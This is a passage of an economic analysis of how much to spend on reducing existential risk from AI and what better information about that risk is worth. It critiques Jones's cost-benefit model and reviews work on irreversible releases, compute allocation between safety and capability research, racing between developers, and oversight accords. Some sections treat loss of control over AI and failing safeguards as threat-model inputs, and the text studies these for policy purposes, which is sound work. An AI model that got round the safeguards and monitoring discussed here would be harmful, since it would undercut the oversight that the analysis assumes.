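Without any spending the risk is δ₀. A share φ of it is removable, and each further dollar removes less than the one before.

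| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of remaining life today | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5–15 million |
| Curvature of enjoyment, θ | 2 | Fixed |
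| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

The effectiveness parameter α equals −T ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 at baseline. Setting θ to 2 means that an extra dollar of consumption matters four times as much if consumption halves.

The value of life must be lower for longer periods, because people will be older when the risk arrives. Jones's typical American is 40 and expects to live another 40 years, so 30 will be left after a ten-year period. He therefore uses $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption, which discounting reduces to 122 years. The same rule reproduces his results for periods of five and 20 years, so he appears to have applied it consistently.

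With these values, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk were below about 0.24%, it should spend nothing.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
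| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in five years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones then drew 10 million sets of parameters from the ranges above and solved the model for each. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the draws and zero in 33.1%, mostly those in which the risk was low or spending achieved little.

Jones's January 2025 draft used the same parameters and had the same results. The March version, the source of the figures here, adds the risk remaining in each case and is a little more cautious. Based on the same quick estimate, Jones wrote in January that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" and in March that it "could be optimal." In slides from August 2025, he repeated the results but closed with a much smaller figure, saying it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.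 In the abstract of his published chapter, he still claims that spending at least 1% a year can be justified in most scenarios. He still quoted the average of about 8% in January 2026, in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The model seems to undercount the cost of the spending. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how much risk it removes, so 10% of GDP a year adds up to one full year's GDP and removes half of the removable risk. But when he weighs the spending against the value of life, which he measures in years of consumption, he counts only one year's spending as the cost.

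In dollar terms, the baseline policy fails the cost-benefit test that it came from. It cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million per life. Annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs roughly $88,000.

Charging for all ten years changes the best level of spending as much as dividing the risk by ten would. At a risk of 1%, the country should then spend nothing, and it should start spending only once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The quick estimate of 1.8% of GDP falls to about 0.18%. Jones's simplest argument is free of this error because it spreads the $100,000 over 20 years, which gives about 5% of GDP a year. But that is the price of removing the whole 1% risk, and his baseline assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of it.

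Large spending can still be reasonable for some people after this correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. When the cost of all ten years is counted, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk at 3%, which would justify about 2.7%, and the superforecasters estimated it at 0.38%, which would justify no spending. The tournament forecasts run to 2100, so the risk over ten years would be lower. The case for spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than Jones's results suggest.

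### What it is worth to know the risk

In each draw of the simulations, Jones solves the model as if the country knew every parameter, and the 8.1% is the average of those informed choices. A country that doesn't know the parameters has to pick one level of spending for all of them. The spread in spending across the draws doesn't measure how much the country would gain from better information, because that gain also depends on the payoffs, which the spread doesn't show.

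Jones doesn't calculate a value of information, so the figures in the rest of this section are new calculations using his published formula and baseline parameters. They also use his cost of spending. Counting that cost for all ten years would multiply both the risks and the values by ten.

Suppose the risk, δ₀, is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. If the country has to choose how much to spend before it knows which, the payoff depends on δ₀ only through its average, 1%, so the country spends 15.8% of GDP.

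1. Measure the payoff as −1/c − 122.1 × δ(x), leaving out terms that never change. Income is 1, and c is consumption as a share of it.
2. Without the answer, c is 0.842 and the average remaining risk is 0.667%, so the payoff is −2.002.
3. If the country learns that the risk is 0.1%, it spends nothing and the payoff is −1.122.
4. If it learns that the risk is 1.9%, it spends 22.7% of GDP, which reduces the risk to 1.15%, and the payoff is −2.694.
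5. The average payoff with the answer is −1.908, so the gain is 0.094.

The unit is one year of consumption per person, valued at today's level of consumption, so the answer is worth about 9.4% of a year's consumption, or $5,300 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $1.8 trillion. The country should pay somewhat less, at most about 6.6% of a year's consumption, because the money would come out of income it may also need to reduce the risk.

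| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 1.9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without the answer | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Spending with the answer | 0% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Gain from the answer | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.094 |

Almost four-fifths of the answer's value comes from the case where the risk turns out to be low. Knowing the answer saves some lives, since the average remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.62%, but it mostly saves money that the country would have spent on a minor risk. In this example, the country would spend less on average if it knew the truth, although people who call for more research into AI risk usually expect it to justify more action.

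If the country pays for all ten years, the answer is worth nothing, because spending nothing is best whether the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 1.9%. A mistake about units can therefore change the value of the same answer from $1.8 trillion to zero. The published values, multiplied by ten, apply to a country that thinks the risk is either 1% or 19%. That country would switch between the same levels of spending as before, and the answer would be worth 94% of a year's consumption, or almost $18 trillion for the United States.

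Under either version, this answer would be worth nothing to our funder, whose ceiling was $24 million, if both of its grants remove a fixed share of the risk, because the grants would still rank in the same order. The country in Jones's model can change its total safety spending, from nothing to 22.7% of GDP, or about $7 trillion a year. But the model has only one kind of safety spending, so it can't be used to value the answer the funder needs, which is what to spend the money on.

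Many people who cite the trillions probably have in mind a country that spends almost nothing on AI safety. If such a country learned the risk and acted on it perfectly, it would gain 0.313 units over continuing to spend nothing. It could gain 0.219 of those units, or 70%, by spending 15.8% of GDP without learning anything. That 70% comes from acting on what people already believe, so a study deserves credit for it only if the country would never have acted without the study.

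### Future generations and enormous stakes

These figures count only people alive today. To include later generations, Jones adds the value of their welfare to V. His modest example adds one future generation the same size as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The best spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but reaching 29.5% requires about a 3.7-fold increase, presumably because he doesn't shorten the lives of people not yet born. In the simulations, average best spending rises to 18.4% of GDP and the share of draws with zero spending falls to 15.0%.

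It is hard to say how much weight to give future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on a prominent longtermist argument from the value of the far future, because it would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices to lower the risk of existential catastrophe. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preventing catastrophes without that argument.

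The weight should also depend on how much risk remains after the current danger. Jones assumes that extinction by AI can happen only once, and he accounts for other risks through the discount factor. If humanity instead faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, surviving this century would bring four more centuries on average, compared with 99 if the chance were 1%. People who think the future will remain dangerous have less reason to pay for survival now, even if they care about future generations just as much.

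In a 2022 paper on judging existential risk, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock argued that even modest gains in knowledge would be very valuable because so many lives are at stake. Jones's model offers some support. Suppose a study can tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 1.9%, but is right only 60% of the time. A "high" result raises the average risk from 1% to 1.18%, and the country adjusts its spending to 17.6% of GDP. A "low" result lowers the average risk to 0.82%, and spending to 13.7%. The gain is only 0.0025 units, about a fortieth of the value of certainty, but it is still worth $47 billion for the United States. The funder would ignore a study that weak because its two grants don't allow small adjustments.

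The value of knowledge rises more slowly than the stakes, so the argument goes wrong if it treats that value as a fixed share of them. Including Jones's one future generation raises the stakes 3.7-fold, but raises the value of learning the risk for certain only from 0.094 to 0.146. If the stakes were 100 times as large as in the baseline, the value would be 0.36, less than four times its baseline level. When the stakes are higher, the country spends more whatever the risk turns out to be, so learning the risk corrects a smaller mistake relative to the stakes.

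Higher stakes can make an answer worthless. Suppose the only choice is whether to adopt a programme that costs 10% of GDP for ten years and removes half of the removable risk. Its cost is 0.111 units, and its benefit is 0.031 if the risk is 0.1% and 0.580 if the risk is 1.9%. The two risks are equally likely, so the country adopts the programme without further information. Learning the true risk is worth 0.040, because the country would skip the programme if the risk were 0.1%. If the stakes were four times as high, the benefit would exceed the cost even at 0.1%, so the country would adopt the programme in either case and learning the risk would be worth nothing.

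Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's argument therefore works best for decisions between nearly equal options, or for decisions that someone can and will adjust by degrees. Having many lives at stake doesn't ensure that any of these conditions is met.

### Whether the money would work

The least supported numbers in Jones's model are those for how much spending reduces the risk. At baseline, spending a full year's GDP reduces it from 1% to 0.75%. No one has measured anything like this effect, so he varies the effectiveness over nearly the whole possible range.

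In the model, the product of φ and δ₀ alone determines the removable risk and therefore how much to spend, so finding out whether money can help may be worth as much as finding out how large the risk is. Suppose the risk is known to be 1%, but there is an even chance that either all of it is removable or none of it is. The country spends 15.8% of GDP if it doesn't know which is true. If it finds out, it spends 23.2% when the risk is removable and nothing when it isn't. The gain from finding out is 0.119 units, compared with 0.094 from learning whether the risk was 0.1% or 1.9%.

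The shape of the risk function also favours spending. In the model, the first dollar does the most good, no minimum amount is necessary, and more money never increases the risk. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, doubts that last assumption. They point out that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it, and worry that an institution spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing would. If that is possible, a small trial of how well the money works could be worth far more than the model implies, because the model leaves out the harmful spending that a trial could prevent.

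Another commenter compares Jones's $10 million per life with the roughly $5,000 that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell spend to save a life in poorer countries. The comparison matters to a donor who can help anyone, but it is less relevant to Jones's question of what people would pay to protect themselves. It also doesn't show how much it would cost to save a life through AI safety.

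Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also arrive at a large figure, but without estimating how effective safety spending would be. They compare AI that might cause extinction with a future in which AI certainly brings abundance but society pays a share of its consumption every year, forever, to keep it safe. They find that a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10% of consumption, even with the relevant probabilities set at 1%, which they treat as consistent with LeCun's low estimates. This figure is what society would be willing to pay for complete safety, whether or not it can be bought. Jones's model also accounts for how much safety each dollar provides.

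In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether a country can buy safety separately from AI itself, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays powerful systems also delays their benefits, and the model doesn't include that loss. He also doubts the survey estimates of the risk, because respondents tend to misjudge small probabilities and to be swayed by how the question is framed.

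Two of his other suggestions would change the value of information directly. First, society might dislike not knowing the probability and plan for the worst plausible case. In the two-risk example, such a country would spend 22.7% of GDP from the start, so learning that the risk is 1.9% would not change its spending, and only learning that the risk is lower would have any value. Second, people learn about the danger as they adopt AI. If the country could revise its spending each year, it would learn some of the answer without a study, and a study would be worth only what it added by coming sooner.

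Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests the value of life against what governments spend to prevent extinction. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defense over roughly ten years, and that this cut the risk to the average American by about 1.2 in 100,000 over a decade. Dividing the cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure. If his formula used that value, the best spending on a 1% AI risk would be zero.

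Chevalier doesn't conclude that the lower value is correct. Her estimate relies on a guess that the programme halved the risk, and the public may find small probabilities hard to judge. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She also points to free-riding. A country that prevents extinction pays the whole cost, while most of the people it protects live elsewhere. For AI, other countries might even respond to one country's restraint by taking more risks.

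Free-riding would also affect the value of an answer. In Jones's model, the typical person pays for safety and receives all of its benefits, so learning that the risk is 1.9% is enough to make that person spend 22.7% of GDP. A government that expects others to pay could accept the same finding and spend very little.

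## Answers that come late, go unused or raise the danger

An accurate answer can arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. The delay does more harm when nobody can undo the decision.

### Keeping options open

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take them back, because anyone may have copied them. Suppose a developer thinks publication has a 60% chance of bringing 5 units of public benefit a year for two years, and a 40% chance of doing 5 units of damage a year instead.

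| | Harmless (60%) | Harmful (40%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Publish now, learn the truth after a year, withdraw if harmful (if that were possible) | 10 | −5 | 4 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, and better than waiting if the developer will learn nothing in the meantime. If the truth will come out within a year, waiting is better. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3, and economists call that difference of 2 the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), with wilderness in mind that nobody could restore after building on it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility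 effect. The effect doesn't require risk aversion, since the comparison uses only the averages in the table.

The last row shows the effect of irreversibility. If the developer could withdraw the weights, it should publish them at once, because it would get the first year's benefit and could still use the answer.

Waiting is worth less if the option it preserves won't last. If a competitor is about to publish a similar model, a developer that withholds its own protects the public for only a few months. It can also be unclear which choice is the irreversible one. A funder might keep a doubtful research programme going because a team that breaks up takes years to rebuild. But a programme with salaried staff is also hard to close, especially if the staff are the only people who can judge the work, so concern about irreversibility could also count against starting one.

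Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. Each sector of their economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Before that, a planner should move a sector to the new technology only if

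αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate per year at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The term in brackets is everything the sector would then lose.

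As years pass without a disaster, the planner's probability of one, μ, falls, and more sectors should switch to the new technology. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the exposed sectors would be unable to switch back, and damages would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the model's formula, even the safest sectors wait about 18 years, and μ has fallen to about 3% by year 40.

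If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a few years' delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when damages are large. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster growth speeds up adoption.

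The planner learns only from the passage of time, however many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risk, or might teach society about misuse, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn by adopting a technology and faster adoption is generally better. The case for waiting therefore depends on the assumption that waiting is informative.

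### Answers that arrive anyway

Some of what funders want to know will come out whether or not they pay for it. Developers will train larger models in any case, and the results will show whether scaling still works. A study of that question is useful only if it gives funders the answer sooner, and its value depends on what they can do with the extra time.

If our funder would otherwise never find out whether alignment is tractable, learning the answer lets it cut expected risk by a further 2.0 basis points. But suppose developers' own work will answer the question in a year, and grants lose 5% of their effect for each year of delay. The funder can then wait and expect to cut risk by 8.4 × 0.95 = 7.98 basis points. A study that gave the answer today would add only 0.42 basis points, so the most the funder should pay for it out of its $100 million falls from $24 million to $5 million.

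| When the answer would arrive anyway | Best plan without a study | Ceiling for a perfect answer today |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | Wait | $5 million |
| In three years | Wait | $14 million |
| In six years or more | Back technical research now | $24 million |

If a year's delay reduced a grant's effect by 30% instead of 5%, waiting for the answer would cut risk by only 5.9 basis points. Funding technical research immediately would cut it by 6.4, so the funder would do better not to wait, and having the answer today would again be worth the full $24 million. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore discount a study's value less when its answer would arrive later anyway, provided that the study can be finished before events reveal the answer.

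Some answers also come from events that do harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the bad news is a disaster, and the only good news is that none has happened. Safeguards on AI systems more capable than their developers pose the same problem. Developers will learn from training runs how capable these systems are, but they may not learn that a safeguard is inadequate until it fails. A funder that can't pay for everything should leave tracking capabilities to developers and look for tests that could expose inadequate safeguards early.

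### Committing before the answer

Decision-makers sometimes have to commit before they learn anything. Gan's model estimates the resulting loss for a regulator that controls how one AI company divides its computing power.

At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. At that speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Gan takes the 18-month figure, and a 75% probability that humanity loses control during that time, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down all later danger, so knowledge helps more the earlier it is gained.

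The regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability milestone may slip by more than a year, a limit that stands in for the risk of being overtaken by a rival.

The regulator doesn't know how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and looks for the fixed split with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here means how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best split the regulator would have picked had it known the truth. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free once capability research ends, the best fixed split gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety research and 35.5% to customers. These are some of the results:

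| How safety research turns out | Risk at full speed | Risk with the fixed split | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% | 0 |
| As expected, but it also advances capabilities | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |
| Advances capabilities and scales with compute | 59% | 36% | 5.9 |

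Learning how productive safety research is could put the regulator's estimate of the risk anywhere from 31% to 97%, but the regulator would choose the same split every time. Even if productivity is low and the risk is therefore high, it can't do better than spend its whole allowance on safety. Gan finds that in the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, a fixed split is never more than 0.28 points worse than an informed choice, for any of the tested budgets and assumptions about what customers can use.

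Spillover into capabilities is different because it changes how much safety work the regulator can choose without breaking its promise to customers. Gan assumes that, with spillover, a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Extra safety work then sets customers back less, since better models arrive sooner, and an informed regulator would choose more of it. A regulator that doesn't know whether spillover exists can't risk this, because without spillover the extra work would break the promise. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether productivity is weak would leave it at 5.9.

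Gan doesn't put probabilities on the 13 cases. A regulator that saw a 25% chance of spillover, with safety research otherwise as expected, would gain about 1.4 percentage points from finding out. That is nearly 70 times the 2.0 basis points our funder gains from learning about alignment. The regulator's answer is worth more mainly because it determines how a leading company uses all its compute during the most dangerous 18 months, and because the scenario starts from a 75% risk.

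The model has many limits, most of which Gan states:

- The danger at each stage is an assumption, drawn from one scenario.
- Only one company is regulated, and its rivals don't react.
- Compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does.
- The rules may not be the best possible, since Gan searched only simple ones.
- Information is free and perfect, and the regulator can't revise its split later.

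The finding about productivity also covers a limited range. Gan's lowest case is a quarter of the expected level, but if customers can't use the compute that becomes free, who should give up compute for safety can change at about 14% of that level. In the model, the regulator also knows whether customers can use that compute, a commercial question that few people would list among the uncertainties of AI safety. If the regulator wrongly assumed that they could, and took all the extra safety compute from customers, it would leave the risk 2.85 points higher than necessary, which is ten times the worst regret without spillover.

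A rule that responds to evidence would depend less on these guesses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, reports Koh and Sanguanmoo's result that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how people will learn about a technology's dangers.

### Why good compromises make answers less valuable

Gan's fixed split is a low-regret policy, meaning it does nearly as well as the best choice however the facts turn out. Such policies make further research less valuable, as hedging did for our funder.

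Suppose somebody offers our funder a third grant that cuts risk by 9 basis points if alignment is tractable and 5 if it is hard. Technical research is better in the tractable case, at 10, and governance work is better in the hard case, at 6. But the third grant's average is 7.4, higher than either of the others, so the funder should choose it if they can't learn which case is true. Learning the truth would still raise the expected cut to 8.4, so perfect information is now worth 1.0 instead of 2.0, and the ceiling falls from $24 million to $12 million. For any option the funder already has, perfect information can't be worth more than the most that option could fall short of the best one. The funder can calculate this limit without knowing any probabilities.

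In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to legislation. They are unsure whether automating AI research will become dangerous, and whether slowing it would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would have few downsides or be clearly useful even if the danger never appears. The measures must also target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

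Technology that helps society withstand disruption would be useful in many possible futures, so a government that adopted it would have somewhat less reason to pay for a precise forecast of the danger from AI.

Other items on the list make information more valuable. Fist and colleagues want governments to define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk, and to develop ways of shifting a company's resources into safer work once it crosses one. They say this would be impossible without preparation now. A government without such a plan can do little with the news that a company has crossed a threshold.

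Calling a policy low-regret is also a claim about its payoffs, and that claim may be wrong. One of the seven areas Fist and colleagues cover is extending the American lead over China, which they think would give more time to manage the risks. Someone who thinks competition is the main source of danger might greatly regret that policy.

### Who acts on a finding

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that knowing a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can stop its development or release. Developers can stop their own releases, so the value of knowing depends on when they would want to.

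Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause $30 billion of damage. Delaying the release to fix the fault would cost $5 billion. Without a test, releasing is the better choice, because the expected damage is $3 billion. A perfect test would let the company delay only if the fault exists, which is worth 10% of $25 billion, or $2.5 billion, to society as a whole. A company that would pay for only a fifth of the damage would still delay if the test found the fault, because its $6 billion share exceeds the $5 billion cost of delay. But if fear of losing its lead raises its own cost of delay to $7 billion, it will release the faulty model anyway, and the test will have no value to the company or to society.

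The public evidence from 2026 roughly fits this. Gan reports that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its planned stock market listing, describes postponing some launches and restricting early access to some models to give its safeguards time to catch up. Those decisions cost revenue, and they resemble the extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 after inconclusive tests for biological weapons risk. In both cases the concern was about a particular product, and the developer could respond by holding it back or restricting it. Anthropic's own account doesn't show how often it went ahead despite a worrying result.

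Findings that would require slower development overall face more resistance. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. They will need to earn a profit on that spending. The stock market valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking also depend on continually improving models. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company values compute for research above the revenue it could earn by selling that compute to customers. If so, Anthropic would lose more by cutting research than by responding to such findings in any other way.

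Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that employees at AI companies invite him to speak and keep asking themselves whether they should stop. That suggests people inside the companies are hearing his arguments, but the companies have kept scaling. Readers who change their minds may also lack the authority to change the plan.

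The US president has that authority over a whole country's developers but doesn't want to use it. Mills reports that Donald Trump repeated in September 2026 that he won't slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He wasn't responding to a particular test result, so his statement is better evidence of how he responds to general arguments than of what he would do if a specific model proved dangerous. That month he also backed a White House accord in which, according to Gan, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord should produce more findings, but it reserves no compute for safety research and doesn't specify what anyone would give up in response to those findings.

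With so few cases, a funder can't reliably estimate how often findings are used, but it can still rank proposals by how likely their findings are to be used. The company that built a model could plausibly use a test that identifies a fault in it and a fix that takes weeks. A study concluding that every company should slow down needs a government to act, and the government that matters most has said it won't. Such a study could become very valuable after an election or a serious incident, so having it ready has some option value.

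Even without new research, liability could make companies more likely to act on safety findings. Mills notes that AI optimists point to companies' civil and criminal liability for unsafe products. In the $30 billion example, a company that had to pay for half the damage would compare $15 billion with $7 billion and delay the release.

### When rivals learn too

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers a lone agent's expected payoff. But AI developers have rivals, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how information can leave everyone worse off when developers compete.

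In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

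Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The published formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0.50 |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 0.29 |

In a race between two teams that both take full precautions, a team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning. If it cut its precautions slightly, it would win a little more often, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the gain. Once both teams' capabilities are public, the leader knows the exact size of its lead. It takes only as many precautions as that lead allows, because if it took more, the other team could overtake it by taking none. When the two are close, the leader takes almost no precautions.

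If one team secretly learns both teams' capabilities, while the other knows nothing and takes full precautions, the informed team keeps taking full precautions when it is ahead. When it is behind by less than 1, it cuts its precautions just enough to win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.71, consistent with Good's theorem, but its rival's falls to 0.125 and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 17%. In the table, both teams lose because both learn the capabilities and each responds to what it knows the other will do. A team could promise to ignore what it has learned, but its rival would have no reason to believe it.

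More knowledge can sometimes lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if both teams' capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing more where rivalry is mild and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, and keeping more secret elsewhere. They also warn that secrecy can undermine trust, which may matter more than the information. In the two-team table, the risk with public information is 42%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 23%, while making the information private lowers it only to 33%.

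Full ignorance was the safest case in every version, but it no longer applies. Armstrong and colleagues could argue in 2013 that teams didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now measure their models constantly and publish many of the scores.

The model also covers only one kind of information. It assumes that the teams already know how precautions affect the risk, so it doesn't show what would happen if they learned that the danger was greater than they had thought. Later models disagree about whether such news would matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that share the risk of a disaster and can race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Convincing both firms that the risk is high would therefore be very valuable. In *Strategic Preemption Under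 Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the winner gains so much that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Waiting normally becomes more valuable as mistakes become more harmful, but the fear of coming second cancels this effect. A better estimate of the damage would be worth nothing in that kind of race because nobody would act on it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace, presumably because a firm can't tell whether its rival is holding back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to a broken promise. Secrecy therefore looks better in a single race than between companies that must keep an agreement going for years.

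### Findings that speed up or excuse risky work

Safety findings can also raise the danger without revealing anything about a rival. Better methods for making a model do what people want tend to make it more useful, and so more attractive to deploy. Gan includes this kind of overlap among the spillover cases and treats it as a saving because the regulator turns faster progress into more safety work, but an unregulated company might just finish sooner.

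A reassuring test result can also do harm. Suppose a developer will release a model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, while the public would accept only 0.5%. The developer currently puts the chance at 3%, so it holds the model back. Then it gets a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. The model has a 78% chance of passing. If it passes, the estimated risk falls to 0.8%, which is below the developer's limit but above the public's, and the developer releases it. The test leaves the developer better off by its own standards, but overall it raises the public's risk of catastrophe from this model from zero to 0.6%.

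The same test would protect the public from a bolder developer that releases any model with an estimated risk below 5%. Without the test, this developer would release the model, with a 3% chance of catastrophe. With it, the developer would hold the model back after a failure, when the estimated risk is 11%, and the overall chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.6%. So whether a test helps or harms depends on what the developer would have done without it. Given the commercial pressure Mills describes, the bolder developer seems more typical, which favours testing, though a test that is too easy to pass could still tempt a cautious company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

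Findings also go out of date. *Against racing to AGI* notes that some safety methods work only while capabilities stay within a certain range. A study showing that a method contains today's models could encourage a company to build models that the method can't contain.

One response is to restrict who sees sensitive information. Fist and colleagues generally favour publication, since the leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the basic technical facts already, but would give some sensitive findings only to the US government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Keeping the summaries confidential could inform a regulator without showing a rival how close it is to the developer, but it would also prevent outside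 researchers from checking them.

Teams could also share evidence about their precautions instead of their progress. If Armstrong and colleagues' two teams had an enforceable agreement to take full precautions, publishing their capabilities would do no harm. The risk would be zero, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.50 before it learned who was ahead. But a team slightly behind could win by breaking the agreement, so each would need a way to check on the other. Fist and colleagues recommend faster work on verification technology for this reason. Gan cites research suggesting that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from everyday use. It is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, which an agreement to move compute between the two would require.

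Our funder can include these harms when it estimates a study's value. The 80% accurate alignment study had a net value of about 0.11 basis points. A one in a thousand chance that publishing it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.1 percentage points would cancel that out. The funder can use the results to choose its own grant without publishing them, so it should decide before commissioning the study who will see them.

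## What answers would cost and what is spent on them now

The prices of the studies our funder considered were all made up, including the $3 million for the study that was 80% accurate. Judging whether funders in general spend too little on answers requires real prices and the amount they already spend.

Few people have published figures for both what answers would cost and what is spent on them now. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk that also copies funders' grant records, recommends in a table that $100–200 million a year be spent on resolving the main uncertainties, and lists current spending as "≈$20-30M". That would be roughly a three- to tenfold increase.

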